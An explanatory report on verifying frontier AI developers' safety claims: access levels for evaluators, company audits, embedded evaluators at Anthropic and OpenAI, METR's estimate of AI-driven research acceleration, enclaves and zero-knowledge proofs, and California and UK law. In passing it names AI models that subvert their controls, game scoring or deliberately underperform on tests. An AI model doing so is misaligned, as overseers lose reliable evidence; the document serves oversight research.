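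Under the proposal, authors would list each safety claim in their paper, its scope and the materials someone would need to check it. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

- **Public:** the authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled:** release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials, and the authors publish a summary.
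- **Restricted:** the authors can't share the materials even in confidence, so they may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

The third tier is the most useful part because it lets authors keep evidence secret if they give up the strong claim. In a NeurIPS paper, OpenAI could not use its unpublished virus data to argue that Astra is below the Critical level unless reviewers could at least examine the data in confidence. Reviewers could then look for scoring errors, leaked answers or a test that was too hard, though they might still disagree about the threshold.

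The proposal also depends on finding reviewers whom developers would trust with dangerous material, and it would apply only to papers submitted to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that system cards cite NeurIPS research, so stricter rules there could improve the methods developers use. But a developer that disliked the rules could keep its strongest safety claims in its system cards, which no conference reviews.

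## How can outsiders check a developer's results?

Outsiders can check only what the developer gives them access to. Anyone with an account can test whether a released model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, but checking most other safety claims requires material that only the developer has. A company's statement that outsiders tested its model therefore means little unless the company also describes what access they had.

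### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide model access into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets evaluators train it further.

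The table shows the kinds of claim that each sort of access helps an outsider check.

| What the outsider gets | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | The product refuses a certain request, or gets a certain score with its safeguards on |
| Black-box access before release, with a version that doesn't refuse | The safeguards are hiding no dangerous ability that ordinary questioning could reveal |
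| Grey-box access | A score is precise, and not the luck of a few answers |
| White-box access | Further training doesn't bring out a hidden ability |
| Training data, internal documents and test records | The developer ran the test as it said, on questions the model hadn't seen |
| Staff and internal systems, for weeks or months | The company follows its own procedures, and unfinished models behave safely when staff use them |

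Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice virology question. An evaluator with black-box access has to estimate this by asking repeatedly, and after 20 tries the margin of error is still about 20 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read off the 30% at once, if the model answers without reasoning first.

Outside evaluators need time as much as they need tools. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones, fix any faults and run them again.

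Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access and information. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, is for a model that is much more capable than the last. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, is for a step change in capability or a release that depends on the result. They match these levels to three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. The match is their own interpretation, as the code doesn't specify what access each standard involves. A developer that offers an ordinary interface and a short briefing can therefore still argue that this is appropriate.

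Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. In extreme cases, a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to help with a real cyberattack. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

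Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries can deal with most of the security risks of outside access. For example, companies can give auditors accounts that expire, or show them documents only in a supervised room. A developer can also let evaluators run some white-box tests through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Cryptographic checks might one day prove a result without revealing the model, but they are still too slow for routine use on large models.

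### The European rule on outside evaluators

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to outside testing. Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires them to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators qualify if they have the right expertise, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

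The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer looked for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

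The exemption for similarly safe models is sensible for small updates, but it relies on the developer's own judgment of its model. A developer that has missed a dangerous ability may sincerely believe that the model is no riskier than its predecessor, and so skip outside evaluation where it is most needed. The exemption for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one depends on the terms they offer. Although the code requires adequate time and access, a developer may offer only ten days and impose a long list of restrictions, and good evaluators may turn the job down.

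### From testing models to auditing companies

Even an accurate test of a model can miss a danger in the company that owns it. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose auditing whole companies. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

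Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. These describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whereas access levels describe what the evaluator got to see. At lower assurance levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company.

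A developer might claim that its model scored 33% on a virology test with its safeguards off. In a low-level audit, the auditor might read the records the developer supplied and confirm that they show 33%. With more access, the auditor could choose which records to inspect, rerun the test and look for higher scores that the developer had left out. In a top-level audit, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were genuine and that the tested model was the one on sale.

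Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors cannot yet rule out that a determined company has deceived them.

An audit's conclusion would also lapse automatically under certain conditions, such as when the developer replaces the filters that were in place when the auditor approved the model. This is stricter than current practice, where developers leave a system card online without updating it when the product changes.

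To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. Governments would create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. These organisations would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is a reason to make the auditor of auditors independent of them too.

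### Government testers

Government testers don't need developers as paying customers, and they may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators never see. But British and American testers largely depend on developers' consent. The American testing centre at NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to new models before and after release. Later that year, it and UK AISI jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

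In September 2025, OpenAI described what the two governments had done with deeper access. The company had given UK AISI versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and let it read the written reasoning of its safety monitors. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

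This kind of cooperation makes products safer, but it is less useful for holding a company to account, because the developer decides which models the government sees and for how long. British authorities can't insist on examining a model, though the EU's AI Office has some power to compel access. The American centre didn't need the developer's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, because anyone can download the weights. Governments can therefore examine openly released models more freely than the closed ones their own leading companies keep on private servers.

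### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Staff may use a model for months before the public does. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and evaluators can examine those procedures only from inside the company.

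In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access similar to employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

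OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for broad risk assessments | An agreed subject for each assessor |
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; six weeks on site for Transluce |
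| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR takes no money from developers, though it accepts free use of their models. Neither company is legally required to renew its arrangement, and OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce end automatically after a few weeks or months. OpenAI's rules also cover disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

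Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower review of how well the company's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. Transluce is in effect checking the construct validity of OpenAI's tests, which developers rarely let outsiders examine.

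These are serious projects, but they fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme might satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. A fixed scope makes it easier to protect secrets and finish on time, but an assessor who finds a problem in another part of the company may have no right to investigate it.

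OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because if an evaluator can't say what it couldn't see, readers will take a report of no problems as a sign that none exist.

### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the fullest example so far of an outside check on a number tied to a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

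In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR had access to a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it "plausible" that the true factor was above two.

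Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Although 1.97 is less than two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

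METR then published its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

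The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. This lower figure could mean the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

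This result is inconclusive under the decision rule for safety thresholds because the interval includes the threshold of two. Neither Anthropic nor a critic can use it to show whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

The threshold's wording adds another difficulty, because its first condition is about the overall pace of progress, while Anthropic's August statement was about what AI adds. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, then on the simplest reading, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, even though progress was twice as fast as before and AI was the main reason. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic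 has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

Readers can't check a developer's results themselves when the key evidence is redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

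That reason is plausible but awkward, because the best evidence that a company has found a faster way to improve its models is a description of what it found, which competitors would want. Stronger findings about this risk will therefore tend to come with more redactions. Some of METR's redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not reach METR's conclusion.

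The published report still supports the conclusion that Anthropic's scores on well-defined tasks have probably been rising much faster than before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause. Readers have only METR's judgement to support the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The comparison with the private risk report may be the most useful finding. People who read only the public version learned that the factor was below two, but not that Anthropic thought it might be above two. They would probably never have found out if an outsider had not read both versions.

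### Are the evaluators independent enough?

The newsletter writer SE Gyges thinks arrangements like this are nearly worthless, and answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) with a plain no. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but most of its objections still apply.

One objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR can afford to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator also doesn't need as many staff as the company it evaluates, just as an accountant doesn't need to repeat every transaction. But two and a half people can inspect only a small part of Anthropic, and experienced evaluators are harder to find than funding. OpenAI has also chosen METR, so two of the biggest developers now rely on the same small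 team.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the people it checks. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's free use of models is also worth a lot of money, even if METR uses them only for research. The funding links are more indirect. METR received $10 million through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

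METR's record best shows how outsiders can check a developer's results. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising it. METR said that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. In November, METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

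A captured evaluator probably wouldn't behave this way. However, METR ultimately agreed with Anthropic in both of its reviews of these risks that catastrophe was unlikely, so the reviews don't show what METR would do if its findings threatened a major release. Friendship may also affect which questions people think to ask, and disclosure rules can't reveal that. The waiting periods and standard contracts that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, as would using evaluators from outside the small community where many safety researchers know one another.

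Gyges also objects that Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic changed the terms during the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

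METR has the right to disclose such changes, so the public would hear if Anthropic dismissed it. That gives METR some protection but no authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Gyges is right that METR can't do a bank supervisor's job. But the November assessment gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had, which is a good reason to keep such arrangements while governments decide whether to replace them with something stronger.

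### Is it too early to require outside testing?

Some in the industry argue that mandatory outside testing would be premature. There are no agreed tests for the most serious risks, so a law might force companies to pass bad ones. If there are too few competent evaluators, releases could be delayed for months, or new firms could appear that approve whatever their customers send them.

People who want more outside scrutiny share some of these worries. Cotra sees third-party checks as valuable but doubts that developers' safety claims are ready to be audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

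But these problems are more serious for some requirements than for others. It would be premature to demand that an auditor certify that a model will never act against its developer, but developers could already be required to let outsiders rerun a virology test on the version without safeguards, since they allow similar tests when they choose to. A law could guarantee evaluators access, enough time and the right to publish, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts can update as models improve.

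Waiting also has a drawback, because voluntary testing reaches only the companies that agree to it. In its comparison, for example, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that have invited evaluators can still limit what those evaluators examine. If evaluators can practise only where developers let them, their methods will improve most slowly on the questions developers don't want asked.

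## Can a test result be proved without handing over the model?

Even an evaluator working inside the company usually has to trust that the model it tests is the one customers get. Users must also trust the company that hosts the model. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest hosting company could run a cheaper, weaker model and return its answers as if they came from the expensive one.

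Developers keep their models' weights secret because competitors and criminals want them, and evaluators keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't rerun a test to check its result. Hash commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs let them check parts of the result without seeing all of this material.

### Commitments, enclaves and proofs

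A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always has the same fingerprint, but changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a fingerprint, or to recover the weights from their fingerprint. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of its model's weights commits itself to that exact model without revealing it. The fingerprint alone doesn't show that the model took any test, or that customers are using it.

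A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip also takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check this signed fingerprint, called an attestation, to find out which program was running.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. To answer a prompt, a model carries out billions of multiplications and additions. A developer can prove that it did this calculation with the committed weights in roughly five steps:

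1. It records the intermediate values of the calculation.
2. It encodes the record so that one false value anywhere would corrupt a large share of the encoded values.
3. It fingerprints the encoded record, so that it can't change the record later.
4. It uses that fingerprint to generate a list of positions to open, so that it can't pick convenient ones.
5. It reveals the values at those positions, masked with random numbers that hide the weights. The checker confirms that they fit together and match the committed model.

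The encoding makes a short check sufficient. If a developer falsified one step out of a million, someone who checked 100 steps at random would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. But if the encoding spreads the error over half of the values, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or less than 1 in a billion billion billion.

### A worked example

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests in an enclave. Suppose a developer and an evaluator use it for a virology test of 100 questions, on which the model must score below 35%. (The fingerprints here are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

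1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights, 7c1f. The evaluator publishes the fingerprint of its questions and marking code, b20e, after agreeing the test with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts up and creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a file, but only the enclave has the private key that unlocks it. The chip signs a statement that contains the public key and the fingerprint of the enclave's software.
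3. The developer and the evaluator check that statement. Each then locks its own files with the help of the public key and sends them in.
4. The enclave unlocks the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the test. The model gets 33 questions right.
5. The enclave signs the statement "model 7c1f, test b20e, result 33 out of 100" and publishes it in a public log. Only this total leaves the enclave, which makes it hard for the evaluator's code to smuggle out the weights.
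6. When a customer later sends a question, another enclave loads the model and checks that its fingerprint is 7c1f. If the developer has changed a single weight, the enclave stops. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signed link to the test result.

A journalist could now check the signatures, match the fingerprints and compare 33 with 35 without seeing the model's weights or the test questions. But the enclave does not reduce sampling error, so if the 100 questions are meant to represent all similar ones, a score this close to the limit is still inconclusive.

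### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers and ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a graphics chip (GPU) outside an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, and the researchers expect that enclaves on GPUs could cut it to about five times.

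Limited memory also forced them to compress the model by storing each weight less precisely. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the full version 58.9%. Part of the gap arose because the marking software couldn't read some of the compressed model's answers. If the maximum allowed score had been 55%, the compressed model would have passed and the full one would have failed. The design lets an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the two versions. This proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally dangerous.

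Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the test on enclaves from different makers makes the result harder to fake, because people can choose which maker to trust. But it also makes the weights and the questions easier to steal, because a thief can get both by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

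Companies already use this kind of hardware to protect customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools, developed with the security company Pattern Labs, that make data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine credentials only after checking it against "internal reference values". This protects users if Google is honest, but outsiders don't have those values, so they can't use them to find out which model is running.

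### Proving a single answer

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting a chip maker, but for years they were far too slow for large models. In 2024, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, by South and colleagues, proposed using them to verify evaluations. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth between prover and checker.) Schnabl and colleagues described that approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey posted online by dcolley (2026).

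The largest advance so far came in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype its staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The table compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that proved the same model's calculations. The VerInf figures come from an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). According to the article, the hardware and the exact tasks were different.

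| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | About 9 seconds, when it proves many requests together |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check the proof | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

A FlashProve provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests. The prover needs one H100, a powerful AI chip, while the checker needs only an ordinary processor. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

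At these speeds, proving the result of a short quiz is already practical. If 100 virology questions took up 1,024 tokens each, including the answers, proving the whole test would take about 15 minutes on one chip, and checking it would take about half an hour. But *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. Many current models write more than that before they answer a hard question, and the hacking tests described earlier ran to millions of tokens. The developer also has to see the questions to run the model on them, whereas an enclave can hide them.

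Providers could reduce the computation needed by proving only some replies. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so a checker could choose past replies at random and ask for proofs of those. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. By the rule of three, 300 valid proofs in a row would put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of replies that came from another model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the work within each calculation, by opening randomly chosen parts of the record without building a full proof. Its tests used Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. Spot checks of this kind are faster but more likely to miss a small alteration.

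In *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. Its designers used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that the protocol accepts only valid claims and keeps the weights secret. But Pogorelec explains that they don't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

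Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's own calculation for a single response. That isn't enough for AI agents, because a dishonest provider could run the right model and feed it invented search results. For a hacking test, someone would also have to prove that the target computer behaved as the record shows.

### Spotting a swap from the answers

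Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs work only if the provider cooperates. Without its help, an outsider can still look for statistical differences between the model behind a public interface and a trusted copy of the model that was tested.

Suppose the trusted copy answers "heads" 50% of the time when asked to imagine a coin toss. The tester sends the same prompt to the public interface 400 times and gets "heads" in 40% of the replies. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the result is four standard errors below the expected 50%. If the public interface were running the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. In practice, a tester would use many prompts and compare whole answers, because two different models might produce "heads" at the same rate.

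A model's answers can differ from those of the tested version without fraud, for example because the provider compressed the model, added hidden instructions or changed the temperature. These changes may also affect safety, so the tester has good reason to ask about them. For a closed model, the tester needs a reference for comparison, such as answers that an evaluator recorded during the original test under the same settings.

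Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one. A developer could retrain a model to help with one dangerous task and leave its other answers almost unchanged. A provider that recognised the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and send other users' prompts to the cheap one. Anthropic says that judging a model from its output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good. Statistical checks are probably best at catching careless or money-saving swaps, which may well be the most common kind.

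### The US agreement with OpenMined

Governments have also started to look at these methods. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reported that its testing centre, then called CAISI, had signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for working with other people's confidential data. The two organisations plan to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay secret.

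The project will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which according to ExecutiveGov lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it or obtaining a copy. OpenMined had already tried using enclaves for evaluation in 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues thought that work lacked generality and reproducibility.

NIST hopes to use the findings in voluntary standards and best practices. It gives effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what people might measure, so the first results may have little to do with dangerous abilities. The centre had not announced any results by early December.

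### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave will sign a test's result whether or not the test is useful. Commitments do make it easier to criticize the test later, because the evaluator can publish a set of questions after retiring it, and anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that these were the questions it used.

The cryptography also cannot detect poor elicitation. If the agreed code gives a model too few tokens to finish a task, the enclave will correctly certify that the model failed, and a model that deliberately underperforms will get a valid certificate for its low score. A developer might also run a test several times and publish only the best result. A public log would prevent this if the enclave had to record every run at the start of that run, including runs the developer later abandoned.

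The certificate covers only the fingerprinted files. A fingerprint of the weights stays the same when the developer changes the filters or a customer adds tools, even if the change makes the product more dangerous.

A commitment also can't show that the developer has no stronger model. The account of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on ways to verify AI development, mentions that in early 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its latest Mythos model to the public because of concerns about misuse. People knew about that model because Anthropic told them. Another company could prove every answer from its public model while its staff used a more capable one that the company had never fingerprinted.

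To find such a model, a regulator would have to account for the company's computers as well as its answers. Razzaq says regulators could also use FlashProve to confirm that hardware is busy answering requests, which would help show that it isn't training something new. But this would work only for chips the regulator knew about, and inspectors would still have to find the rest.

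## How do accountability frameworks differ from testing standards?

A valid proof that a model scored 33 out of 100 has no effect unless someone was required to run the test and someone else can act on the score. Drink-driving law includes both a testing standard and an accountability framework. Technical rules set the limit for alcohol in the breath and specify how to calibrate the machine that measures it. Other rules let the police stop a driver, make it an offence to refuse the test, and take away the licence of a driver who fails. Enforcement depends on the limit, because otherwise every case would become an argument about how drunk is too drunk, but drivers could ignore the limit if no one enforced it.

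A testing standard for a foundation model is like the alcohol limit and calibration rules in drink-driving law, while an accountability framework is like the police powers and penalties. For example, a testing standard might require a model without safeguards to score below 35% on a specified set of 100 virology questions. An accountability framework might then require the developer to send the result to the regulator before release, and fine developers that don't.

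Knowing whether the testing standard or the accountability framework failed helps identify the fix. If a model passes a test with a score of 20% and then helps a novice grow a pathogen, the standard was wrong, and more inspectors won't fix it. A better test won't help if the accountability framework failed and the developer never ran the test.

### Britain: tests without consequences

Britain has one of the most experienced government testers in UK AISI, but hardly any rules about what happens after its tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop dangerous AI, and liability and redress among the gaps. If UK AISI found that an unreleased model tripled novices' success in a laboratory, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no AI-specific law would stop the release.

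The guidance from NIST and the international network has the same limit, because evaluators follow it only if they choose to.

### California: consequences without a test

California did the reverse in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Before they release a new model, they must also publish the results of their risk assessments and disclose the role of outside evaluators, "if any", according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). They report separately to a state agency on risks from models that only their own staff use.

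SB 53 contains no test, score or minimum level of safety. A developer can break the law by ignoring its own framework, but a weak framework is legal if it covers the required topics.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind this. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 should produce evidence for later rules, because companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

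So far, California has relied much more on trust than on verification. A draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly analysed in July 2025 would have required yearly third-party audits, but the final law does not. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that also required audits. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power, and later ones up to 30%, while SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum penalties under SB 1047 would have been $20 million and $60 million.

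ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without compulsory outside checks, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The allegation against OpenAI over its missing risk tiers fits this prediction. Anyone could see that OpenAI had not published the tiers, but nobody could tell from a published report that a developer had stopped trying to raise a low score. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. (One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

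The law leaves room for testing standards. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, developers must explain how their frameworks relate to recognised standards, such as NIST's risk management framework or ISO/IEC 42001. If a standards body published a virology test with a pass mark, developers would probably have to address it in their frameworks, though they wouldn't have to pass it.

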